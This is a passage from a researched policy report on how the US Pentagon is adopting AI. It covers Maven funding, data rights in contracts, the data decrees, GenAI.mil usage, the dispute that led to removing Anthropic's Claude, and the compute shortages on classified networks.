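The Pentagon has since moved closer to what those officials feared. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Feinberg linked the Maven Smart System's new status as a formal programme to the goal of connecting sensors and shooters. Every combatant command already used the system. Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data analysis systems.

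DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that a budget line called Mission Command Applications was to receive $103 million in 2025, $240 million in 2026 and more than $2 billion in 2027. Over $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would widen access to the Maven Smart System. Planned requests of more than $1.9 billion a year from 2028 to 2031 would bring the five-year total to more than $9.6 billion. Budget officials want to replace "fragmented deployments" of command software with "a single pane of glass".

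So a common layer is returning as one company's product, three years after the CDAO set out to build a vendor-independent one. The budget also pays other companies to build applications on the Maven Smart System. That gives users more choice, but it doesn't remove the cost of leaving Palantir, because those applications would also have to be moved or rewritten.

Less information is available about results. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026), a Pentagon official did not answer directly in August 2026 when asked how far integration had progressed across the commands, or whether all of them could use the newest tools. In February 2026 GAO still listed all three of its recommendations as open: the framework, a way to share lessons, and a plan for the main barriers. "Open" means that GAO had not confirmed enough action to close them,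 so the Pentagon may have done some of the work.

### Using AI to manage secrecy

In October 2026 Feinberg ordered a trial of AI in the classification process. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that a small deployment of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME) should start within six months. If it works, ACME would become the single authoritative reference for all the Pentagon's original classification decisions, which specially appointed officials have made until now. In his memo, Feinberg blames outdated procedures for misclassifications that trap data in separate systems.

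According to an Air Force notice from August, hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions, and they work with outdated software and often classify too highly. The Pentagon also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. A single reviewer who spent one minute on each page and worked 1,800 hours a year would need about 1,300 years to finish it. Software could do this much faster, but if it misjudged 1 percent of the pages, 1.4 million would carry the wrong marking.

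Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mistakes and that most information is probably not very sensitive. He also warned that errors might spread faster and that an adversary might obtain secrets from an ally with weaker security. Facts that are harmless on their own can also reveal a secret when combined. For example, fuel deliveries to an airfield and the number of meals its kitchen serves could together reveal how many aircraft are there.

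ACME would help most where wrong or missing markings block sharing. A more accurate marking might have kept NOFORN off the database that Australia and Britain can't open. It would not have helped Space Command, whose information was already correctly marked, unless the intelligence agencies had agreed to trust the marking and drop their extra approval requirement.

### Missing data or missing permission

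More sensors, more storage and better models would not fix many of the failures in these audits. Opening the NOFORN database, releasing Space Command's files and reaching an agreement between Australia and Japan all depend on permission, which the military services can't always give. But permission alone would not make two incompatible weapons exchange data, and the logistics tool in Central Command took engineering. The missing tagging standard involves both permission and engineering, because someone has to settle the standard before staff can apply it to the files.

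A supporter of the data claim can count all of this, like Palantir's software, as data infrastructure, but that broad definition is little help in deciding how to spend a budget. The planned spending on Mission Command Applications pays for licences, engineers, cloud computing and outside developers, none of which brings the authority to overrule an intelligence agency. The January 2026 order requiring offices to justify refusals to share data addresses permission more directly, but it applies only inside the Pentagon.

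Each release also risks exposing a source. The official who approves it may be blamed for a leak, while a refusal harms a commander somewhere else, so even competent and well-meaning officials will tend to refuse too often. Some refusals will still be right, and neither audit measures how much secret information could safely be classified at a lower level.

The auditors' jobs may also bias them towards finding problems of authority. GAO and inspectors general examine how organisations manage themselves, so they are good at spotting a missing framework or an unwritten policy. They did not test what a command could do if it had permission but kept its old software. The Maven Smart System reached every combatant command while GAO's recommendations were still open, which suggests that money and a usable product can connect a good deal of American data even while control of that data remains unsettled.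 The audits give much less reason to expect the same with allies, because the United States can't decide alone who controls shared data.

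## Audits of data collection, storage, labelling and ownership

In June 2024 Lieutenant Artem Sherbinin told a conference in Washington that each US warship produces about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day. He was technology chief of Task Force Hopper, which the Navy created in 2021 to bring AI to its surface ships. He said the Navy was capturing "miniscule percentages" of the data, too little to train any model. Steckler later quoted the phrase. The original report, by Inside Defense (2024), attributes the loss to limited storage on board. This is one officer's remark, not an audit finding. He gave no exact percentage, and he was also complaining that it was hard to persuade the Pentagon to pay for storage and computing on ships.

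### What a warship can keep

At 150 terabytes a day, a six-month deployment would produce about 27,000 terabytes. Sending the data ashore in real time would take a continuous link of nearly 14 gigabits per second, far more than a warship's satellite links normally carry, so a ship has to discard most of it.

A tiny percentage could still include most of what matters, because many hours of radar data show empty sea and sky. If a ship held the latest hour in temporary memory, about 6 terabytes, and permanently saved the half-hour around each missile or drone attack, a hundred attacks would fill about 310 terabytes, or roughly 1 percent of the deployment's data. A model would also need recordings of airliners, birds and fishing boats, or it would raise false alarms over them. Captain Jesse Black, who commands the Naval Research Laboratory, described the skill required as being able to "shed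 the right data", according to AFCEA's *Data at the Edge*. Public reports don't describe what the Navy's small percentage contains, so outsiders can't tell how much useful data it loses.

Navy officials have also disagreed about where the data gets stuck. Defense One's *The Navy is drowning in data* (2023) reports that Chris Cleary, then the service's principal cyber adviser, was mainly worried about transmitting it at sea. When Houthi forces in Yemen began firing missiles at ships that October, the Navy needed weeks or months to get sensor data off a vessel. Eight months later, according to Sherbinin, it was aiming for as little as 24 hours. Combat led to quick improvements in data transport, but the Navy was still short of storage.

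In August 2025 Stuart Wagner, the Navy department's new data and AI chief, described a different problem. He said the service had to get at the masses of unused sensor data aboard its ships and aircraft (Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025)). If so, the data has already been stored and the barrier is access. Both accounts could be true of different sensors, but the two problems require different purchases.

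The Navy has since begun to act on both. In March 2026 it received its first Data Edge Collection Kit, which continuously gathers data from a ship's operations in a form that developers can use for AI, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In July 2026 the Navy approved the strategy that Wagner had promised for autumn 2025 (U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026)). It does not appear to have published how much more data the fleet now keeps.

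Organisations also lose the corrections that users make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a civilian body, bought a model that assessed damage to buildings from aerial images. Its staff noticed that the model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that they told the company but kept no record. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined, including the Pentagon, required staff to record such lessons. Recording them takes little effort, and more storage would not fix the failure to do so.

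### Project Linchpin after 2024

The Army's Project Linchpin had trouble with labelling. In December 2023 Colonel Chris Anderson, whose office oversaw the project, told Inside Defense that the project would spend much of 2024 on setup, including gathering, curating and labelling data. In November 2024 he still described the Army's data as scattered and unlabelled.

Anderson described a unit under Central Command that needed to find a specific kind of target and supplied data it had labelled itself. The labels were poor, so Linchpin and a contractor spent a lot of time redoing them before training a model. The model didn't work properly on the unit's computers, because the developers had trained it on graphics processors and the unit's machines had ordinary processors (Breaking Defense's *‘Plug and play’*). The better labels were necessary, but they didn't help the unit until someone dealt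 with the difference in chips.

Linchpin's managers responded mainly with common standards. They worked with the software company Red Hat on shared interfaces and labelling rules, so that products from different companies would work together. Without shared rules, one team may label every lorry "truck" while another separates fuel trucks from troop carriers. Engineers can combine the two sets by relabelling everything in the second as "truck", but they can't separate the first set by type without looking at the images again. NGA, by contrast, has bought labels in bulk through its Sequoia contract.

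Since then the project's name and position have changed more visibly than its data. In October 2025 Brigadier General Kevin Chaney said the Army would probably rename Linchpin and bring it under its next-generation network, though he did not expect the service to give up the capability (Minadeo, 2025, *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*). A month later Alan Shark of George Mason University still named data access, quality and diversity as a leading risk to the project. He told European Security & Defence (2025) that Army sensor data had historically been "siloed, unlabeled, or 'dirty'". Shark was giving an informed outsider's opinion, and "historically" leaves open how much the data had improved.

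Linchpin staff told GAO about other problems. They said the usual Pentagon pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance does not suit AI, and that government buyers often budget for training a model but forget the cloud services and computing power that keep it running. GAO was studying purchasing, so complaints about purchasing were to be expected. Still, Linchpin, which had complained most publicly about labels, also found compute hard to budget for.

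### How a contract can leave the government without its own labels

GAO's April 2026 report provides the most detailed public evidence about ownership. It covers 13 AI purchases at four agencies and draws on 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025. Four of the purchases were military: Maven, Linchpin, an Air Force chatbot called NIPRGPT, and Cyclops, a targeting aid for the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle. Officials at every agency GAO interviewed found it hard to settle who owns data and intellectual property. Some officials running the more established projects thought the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms. Their view partly supports the strong data claim, but GAO doesn't report how many held it.

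A contract can leave the government with fewer rights than its officials expect, because its rights depend partly on who paid for development. Under the Pentagon's usual rules, which the parties can vary by negotiation, the pattern is roughly this:

| Who paid for development | What the government may normally do |
|---|---|
| The government alone | Use the material for any purpose and give it to anyone, including a rival contractor |
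| The government and the company | Use and share it for government work, with the limits normally ending after five years |
| The company alone | Use it inside the government, with tight limits on passing it to other companies |
| The company, for software it sells commercially | Whatever the seller's licence allows |

Officials wrote the data-rights rules for drawings, manuals and computer code, so it can be hard to tell how they apply to labels and trained models. A right to use labels or a model also does little good without a copy, and a company has to deliver only what the contract requires.

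Suppose the drone unit pays a company for a truck-detection service. The unit sends its video, and the company's staff draw boxes around the trucks and store them in the company's database. The company trains a model, runs it on its own servers and sends back alerts. When analysts reject a false alert, the company's software records the correction. If the contract covers only alerts, after three years the unit has its original video and a list of old alerts, while the company has the labels, the corrections and the model.

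If the first company's labels cost $2 million to make, a new supplier would have to spend about that much again, and the first company could underbid it by nearly the same amount. To avoid this sort of problem, NGA's Maven staff held a two-day "data rights summit" of legal, contracting and programme staff to work out what rights to ask for before signing, so that companies could compete for later contracts. GAO confirms that the meeting took place and adds that the staff still wanted more training afterwards. Later Maven contracts have had more specific terms on data ownership.

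FEMA could not share its damage model's outputs with other federal agencies or state governments because it had not obtained the necessary rights when it awarded the contract. An armed force that bought targeting software on similar terms might be unable to pass detections to an ally, even if both governments had approved the exchange.

The Pentagon has had this difficulty with ordinary weapons for years. GAO found in earlier work that military readiness fell and maintenance costs rose when the Pentagon did not or could not get the data rights it needed for a weapon. Without the maker's drawings and repair instructions, a military workshop may have to send a broken part back to the company. The same gap could hamper a model that predicts failures. If an aircraft recorded thousands of fault codes whose meaning only the manufacturer knew, the Air Force would have plenty of data but be unable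 to label it. GAO's finding concerns repairs, however, so it is indirect evidence about AI.

Buying full rights isn't always practical, because companies that paid to develop their own models may refuse to sell them or may charge heavily. One proposal for the XM-30 set a licence fee of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army rejected it and began looking for cheaper licensing. Owning the training data would have helped only if the Army could have found someone else to build a comparable model.

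With Open DAGIR, the CDAO tried to divide ownership in advance. According to Defense Daily, the government would own the data and the infrastructure that holds it, and would only license the applications. This division is clear for the original video but much less clear for the corrections an analyst makes inside a licensed application, so a contract still has to specify who keeps them.

Poor data rights mostly cause harm late, when a force wants to change supplier, share results or reuse labels for a new task. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted results quickly, and weak contract terms did not stop Maven from getting tools to analysts within months. Poor data rights therefore explain slow spread and high cost better than they explain a slow start.

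### Orders to open the data

On 5 May 2021 Hicks, then the deputy secretary, signed a memo called "Creating Data Advantage" that set out five "data decrees". According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *U.S. DoD Data Decrees*, the first four require offices to share data as widely as possible and treat it as the property of the whole department; list it in a federated catalogue, in which each office describes its own holdings and users can search all of them; let other software read it automatically through standard interfaces; and store it so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software. The fifth covers security. According to GovCon Wire (2021), the memo also gave the Pentagon's chief data officer authority to issue guidance on how offices organise their data.

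Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 ordered the CDAO to enforce the same decrees and set a 30-day deadline for catalogues, which ended on 8 February. The memo repeated the order after four years and eight months, which suggests that many offices had not carried it out or had let their catalogues become outdated.

The new memo has more force than the old one. It authorises the CDAO to order the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security rules. Offices that refuse must send their justifications to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is the CDAO's boss and can settle the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can also waive requirements that don't come from law. It can't waive the 180-day limit on keeping intercepted drone signals, because Congress set it, and a waiver would not cancel a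 contractor's rights.

As in Hegseth's January speech, though, data was only one priority. The Department of War memo promises "substantial resources" for compute and makes meeting the 30-day deadline for new models a main criterion for choosing suppliers. It sets up seven showcase projects, including one on drone swarms and one on AI agents for battle planning, but none is chiefly about recording, storing or labelling data. The CDAO must report monthly on how fast the projects field their tools and must measure how much people use them, but the memo requires no measure of how much data is catalogued, labelled or kept.

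The Pentagon does not appear to have announced whether the catalogues arrived or how many refusals the under secretary has reviewed, but there is some indirect evidence from the Army. In April 2026, two months after the deadline, the Army opened a trial Data Operations Center to help units manage their data. The center's director, Colonel Reggie Evans, said it had found "on really day one" that the Army had a data access problem, with data held behind security boundaries or on other systems (Harper 2026, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*). Soldiers still could not reach the data they needed, whether or not the Army had delivered a catalogue.

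The centre runs a ticketing system through which units anywhere can ask for help. Chad Nash, its deputy director, said that problems which took perhaps two months to solve at first now take days. The team documented the process for connecting a unit to data, which nobody had done before, and used AI agents to fill in much of the paperwork. A small staff sped up the work without new sensors, storage or labels, which strongly supports putting access first. Because AI helped solve the data problem, the example doesn't show that data and models are competing priorities. Nash gave no count of solved requests, and he and Evans want the Army to make the centre permanent.

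The centre depends on staff borrowed from other units, because creating permanent posts takes time. The Army has extended the trial to 1 October 2027 while it works on creating those posts. Until then, the number of people it can lend may limit how quickly it opens its data.

The Marine Corps is at an earlier stage. *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship* (Harper, 2026) reports that a message in December 2026 named the "associate data officers" who will manage the service's data domains and appoint "data stewards" under them. An office can compile a catalogue without such people, but someone has to keep it accurate and answer requests. After the data decrees, the Marines took five and a half years to settle who would do that.

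### Audits that found other shortages

Several audits found problems with staffing and management. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) reported that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce or the posts that need AI skills. Officials had defined AI work roles but had not assigned anyone to enter them in personnel databases. In August 2024 the Pentagon said it planned to finish entering the roles by September 2026 and the wider work by March 2027, and that it needed more money. By September 2025 it had sent GAO no further update, and all three of GAO's recommendations remained open, though one had been partly addressed.

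A department that doesn't know how many AI staff it has can't estimate the value of hiring a hundred more. In 2021 a national commission on AI called the Pentagon's talent deficit one of the greatest impediments to being AI-ready by 2025. In GAO's 2026 report, officials at every agency said they lacked experts such as data scientists, who are needed partly to set requirements and judge bids. Skilled staff also decide which data to keep, write labelling rules and negotiate data rights, so a shortage of staff can cause what appears to be a shortage of data.

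Purchasing rules may also be slowing adoption. In June 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on how to buy AI, and warned that its "fragmented approach" risked waste (Inside Defense).

The Pentagon office that promotes Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* report of October 2026 (cited in Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The audit also found that the council coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete in April 2026 (summarised in Bot Mutiny (2026), *Pentagon Responsible AI*). Officials blamed competing priorities for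 the gap in meetings, and said the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) restructured.

The Pentagon argues that testing and clear rules build trust, which speeds adoption. If so, the seven vacant oversight posts slow adoption. But Pentagon offices had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so the vacancies did not stop people from starting projects. Understaffed oversight may affect the tools' reliability more than their number.

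One part of that audit concerns data. GAO surveyed ten military organisations, each about a single AI project. The Air Force replied that it had too little insight into the data and algorithms behind its industry partners' proprietary models. The Marine Corps replied that the tools for checking AI were not available on classified systems. Both are access problems that affect the people who test models rather than those who build them.

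### What auditors look for

Because auditors focus on management, they have little to say about the Navy's discarded radar data. They can't report that a ship kept too little data unless a rule sets how much it should keep. The lack of a public audit is therefore weak evidence that retention doesn't matter. It also explains why the best-known figure in this debate comes from a conference speech.

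Checking against rules also affects how auditors judge progress. After a 2022 audit of the Pentagon's AI strategies, GAO treated one recommendation as met because the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had written guidance describing a yearly review of its strategy. That was a fair test of the recommendation, but it didn't show whether any model had improved. DoD OIG's 2025 evaluation of the effectiveness of the CDAO's governance likewise dealt with how the office manages and buys AI.

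GAO's 2026 study of purchases can't rank the obstacles either. Its auditors collected the complaints that most of the agencies raised, grouped them into six areas, and checked that all five agencies shared them. The areas are data and intellectual property rights, experts, slow purchasing, unclear requirements, testing and price. Because every agency shared all six, the list doesn't show which matters most, and GAO did not try to measure that. Some officials with the most sophisticated systems said that the quality of a supplier's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. This is evidence against algorithms being the bottleneck, but it supports the importance of good suppliers rather than data.

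A project with a learning curve and a log of its labelling costs could apply the marginal test directly. Dated records of each request and its solution, such as the Army centre's tickets, would allow the same test for access. In the 2026 GAO study, officials instead described testing as a shared difficulty and cited the variety of AI systems as one reason.

The Pentagon has also cut staff at the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing later partly recovered. GAO warned that if the shortage continues, the office will struggle to oversee the tests that determine whether weapons work.

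## New general-purpose models as a test of the claim

In 2025 and 2026 the Pentagon got much better models before it had fixed its data. This makes the period a rough natural experiment, since one input changed while the others stayed much the same. If the strong form of the claim that data is the bottleneck is true, better models alone should change little.

Private investors paid for the improvement in models. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that the leading AI companies had raised more than $120 billion in 2025, and argued that the Pentagon should use commercial AI instead of competing with it. Military data systems changed more slowly. The Army's trial data centre had an access problem on its first day in April 2026. In September Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of Pentagon networks, blamed their condition on decades of delayed maintenance, according to DefenseScoop's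 *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). He was worried about cyberattacks, but the same networks carry the data. In an October memo on secrecy, DefenseScoop reports, Feinberg still complained of "dysfunction" in the procedures for handling sensitive information.

The experiment is flawed because nobody kept a comparison group on the old models, and the Pentagon also paid for licences, trained staff and pressed them to use the new tools. A rise in use could be due as much to those measures as to the quality of the models.

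### GenAI.mil and its users

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website through which more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model offered. At the start of the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 people in the Pentagon were using generative AI, on "homebrew" models from an Air Force laboratory and elsewhere, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary for research and engineering (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). More than 1.3 million people had used the new site by 1 May 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*), and almost 1.7 million had by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

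These counts don't all measure the same thing. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users in June. But Mazol said in September that 1.7 million people had ever used the site and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day, so the June figure was almost certainly a running total. Two days after he spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total. Mazol was probably repeating the July number, unless the two officials counted contractors differently. By these figures, between a sixth and two-thirds of the three million are regular users.

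Most of the known uses are office work. ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, is meant for document-heavy jobs in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can set up custom versions for repeated chores such as travel forms (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials have boasted of writing reports to Congress with GenAI.mil (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). By April staff had built 100,000 agents on the site, which are set-ups in which a model carries out a job in several steps.

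None of this shows how much the work has improved. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says that team members may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. That rule raises the number of users whether or not it improves the product. The Pentagon says that GenAI.mil has cut "many tasks from months to days", but the statement, as Martin reports it, includes no specific tasks or timings. If an officer now drafts a report to Congress in one day instead of three, the value of the two days saved depends on how the officer used them and whether the report got worse.

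A second official told Vincent that a paid subscription to Claude on a home computer could do in an estimated twenty minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections. GenAI.mil had no API through which other programs could call its models, it did not work inside an email inbox, and the official could not build agents. Colleagues had built 100,000 agents, so the official probably meant agents that can act in other systems. Claude's quality may explain some of the twelvefold difference, but probably not all of it, because the official could choose among three leading models at work. This is one person's guess about office tasks, but it suggests that once a good model is available, the next limit is whether the model can reach the user's own data and tools.

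Approval delayed the models too. In December 2025 officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini. In June 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It arrived on 31 August, along with Grok. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing beforehand. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) explains that staff may use it with "controlled unclassified information", which the government protects without making it secret. A weak model does not explain the wait, because ChatGPT was on public sale throughout, and neither does missing data, because a user who wants a document summarised supplies the document. The wait was far longer than the 30 days that Hegseth's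 January memo allows for new models.

### How models reached secret networks

Anthropic got Claude through the Pentagon's checks for secret networks in late 2024, before any other AI company. Palantir hosted the model inside those networks. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, it was the only large language model publicly known to be running there until early 2026. Lauren Kahn, a CSET researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of existing software in a few controlled places, where it summarized large amounts of unstructured reporting. It was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

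A summary can still affect who gets attacked. The military has used such models to analyse targets in Iran, and DefenseScoop cites *Wall Street Journal* reports that the military used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In both cases people could act on the model's output even if the model only wrote text.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on secret networks for "lawful operational use". The tools are supposed to help commanders make decisions in complicated situations, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. Oracle soon became the eighth company. Some of the companies build models and others sell chips or cloud services, so an agreement doesn't mean that an analyst has a new tool to use. Federal News Network reported at the time that nobody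 had said when the models would be available. In September Mazol still described wider access on secret, top secret and special access networks as a future step.

Stanley measured the military's use of agents at 894 million tokens a day in "agentic workflows", according to DefenseScoop. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and each averages about three-quarters of an English word. If the agents only read, that would be about 27,000 fifty-page reports a day. The figure doesn't measure how many of those pages changed a decision. Stanley said the obstacles he was trying to remove included computing capacity and the formal permission that a system needs before it can operate on a network or connect to it.

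### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the wording, and the company refused on the 26th. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from an appeals court's opinion.

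The Pentagon acted under two different laws, and the courts have split. Vincent reports that in late August a federal district judge found the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless". On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion 2–1 under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes this ruling as a victory for the president and the Pentagon.

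So the military had to give up the first model on its secret networks for reasons unrelated to data, chips or the model's quality. The dispute also stopped the Pentagon from adding Claude to GenAI.mil. It's less clear whether the two contract terms had held back any military work before the dispute began. Neither Vincent nor Scientific American names an operation that the terms stopped, and Claude had no link to weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected on principle to letting suppliers set rules for the armed forces, but the Pentagon is still subject to some such rules. Palazzolo reports in *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action* that OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, faced a public backlash, and then changed the contract to exclude some forms of domestic surveillance.

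Replacing Claude tests the claim better than GenAI.mil does in one respect, because the data and the surrounding software stayed in place while the model changed. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models is simple. But staff have to take apart each connection built around the old model, the new one needs security approval, and users have to learn its faults. Kahn expected some users to keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

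The 180 days ended on 2 September. Eight days later, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work on secret systems had moved and the rest would move by the end of the month. The Maven Smart System had switched months earlier. A delay of a few weeks is short for an organisation where, according to Kahn, installing Microsoft Office takes months.

It is harder to tell whether the replacements are as good. In May, Federal News Network reported that people across the government considered Anthropic's tools better than its competitors' and that military users were slow to give them up. Michael now says that Maven's users like newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and find Grok much faster than either, but he pushed the change through and can hardly be neutral about it. Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* in October that it was still unclear whether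 the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute. The reports of difficulty they cite date from March, so Michael's account is at least more recent.

Toh and Mullins worry more about the data underneath the models. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, which holds information from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and the government pays to use it. The Pentagon replaced the language model inside that system in a few months. Replacing the system itself would mean reconnecting every source that feeds it, including the 179 that Central Command alone was using by 2024. This suggests that leading models are fairly interchangeable and that a working data platform is much harder to replace. That supports the view that data integration matters most, though it doesn't show whether the military collects or labels enough data.

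### Reading secret data and learning from it

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The plan is best known from summaries such as The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* and Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. These summaries cite no other official, so the account depends on one person.

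Language models on secret networks could already process secret data, because software can copy relevant passages into a model's input when an analyst asks a question. The model retains nothing from that exchange for the next user. Training changes the model's parameters to fit the secret reports, so it can use information from them in any later answer. The military already trains recognition models on secret images. The new proposal would extend this training to general-purpose models and to material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

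Engadget describes the expected gain as more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events the public never learned of. For example, a navy's ships might leave port in an unusual order before a missile test. A model that has not been trained on classified reports can detect the resemblance to an earlier test only if the search software retrieves the right report. A model trained on years of such reports might detect it without a search. Engineers could train the model to predict each next word in the reports, which requires no labelling, although experts would still have to judge its answers. The constraints would then be whether the old reports were kept and whether someone allows their use.

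The risk is a leak inside the armed forces. Aalok Mehta, who once led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole Pentagon used one such model, people could get answers drawn from information above their clearance. Search software can check each document against the user's permissions, but a model's parameters don't record which document each piece of information came from. The Pentagon could train a separate copy for each group of people with the same access. Three secrecy levels would require only three copies, but people also have access to different special access programmes, and ten programmes allow 1,024 combinations. A cheaper solution would be to train only on material that everyone on a network may see, but this would exclude some of the most valuable secrets.

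Under the plan, training would take place in secure data centres, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. The reported terms don't settle who would own the trained copy, and the Pentagon's existing contracts show that owning the data is not enough to keep control of a model built from it. Officials intended to start by testing models trained on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any results. The May agreements, as Martin describes them, cover putting companies' AI on secret networks, and Mazol's plans in September were about giving more people access. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how much better a model performs when it is trained on secret data than when it is only given that data to use.

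### Chips on secret networks

US spy agencies have been unable to fully install or test the latest AI tools, according to The Next Web, because the newest general-purpose models need far more processing power than the government's secret networks were built to supply. These agencies exist to collect data, and companies had already built the models, so the missing input was chips on the secret networks.

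The White House has asked Congress for $9 billion, partly for data centres that can house Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need very large amounts of electricity and liquid cooling. While Congress considers the request, the administration is moving $800 million from other budgets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, allowed the National Security Agency to keep using an advanced Anthropic model to work around the chip shortage, even though the Pentagon, which the agency belongs to, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

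The $9 billion is about thirteen times the ceiling of NGA's seven-year labelling contract, which suggests that officials who had to choose saw compute as an urgent problem. The ratio doesn't prove that chips are worth thirteen times as much as labels, since chips and power stations cost more than human labelling.

OpenAI made a similar case in a letter arguing that the government had underinvested in secure computing. Its main example was Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could use advanced models securely when they became available because it had capacity ready. OpenAI has a stake in the argument because it sells models that would run on the new chips, but the spy agencies' experience supports its argument.

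More money will not end the chip shortage quickly. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the whole industry in 2026 and notes that new factories take years to build. The marginal test therefore gives less support to spending on chips than the shortage alone would suggest. Private companies are adding some capacity. CoreWeave and Leidos plan to run an AI cloud in data centres approved for secret intelligence work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Amazon Web Services has opened a secret-level cloud service for defence contractors and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*).

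In September Stanley said that capacity for compute would be "difficult for us to overcome", and that the Pentagon should choose models of the right size for each job to cut the cost of running them. Better access to data would make this problem worse, and an office that opens its data may run out of computing capacity. If answering a question means reading twenty documents of 2,000 tokens each, the model has to process 40,000 tokens. If the office connects enough databases that forty documents are relevant, the model has to process 80,000.

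### Which tasks the new models freed from the data barrier

The rise in use from 80,000 people to well over a million contradicts the strong claim's prediction, but only for some kinds of work. The effects on different tasks look roughly like this:

| Task | What general-purpose models changed | What mostly limits it now |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting or summarising a document that the user already has | Nobody has to train a model on military data | Security approval and human checking |
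| Answering questions from records held in many places | Nobody has to label the records first | Access to the records |
| Summarising secret intelligence reports | Nobody has to label the reports first | Approval, access across secrecy levels, and chips |
| Recognising a new enemy vehicle in drone or radar images | Less labelling in some cases | Real images of the vehicle in realistic conditions |
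| Predicting when an aircraft part will fail | Easier use of manuals and mechanics' notes | Sensor records, and fault codes that contractors keep |
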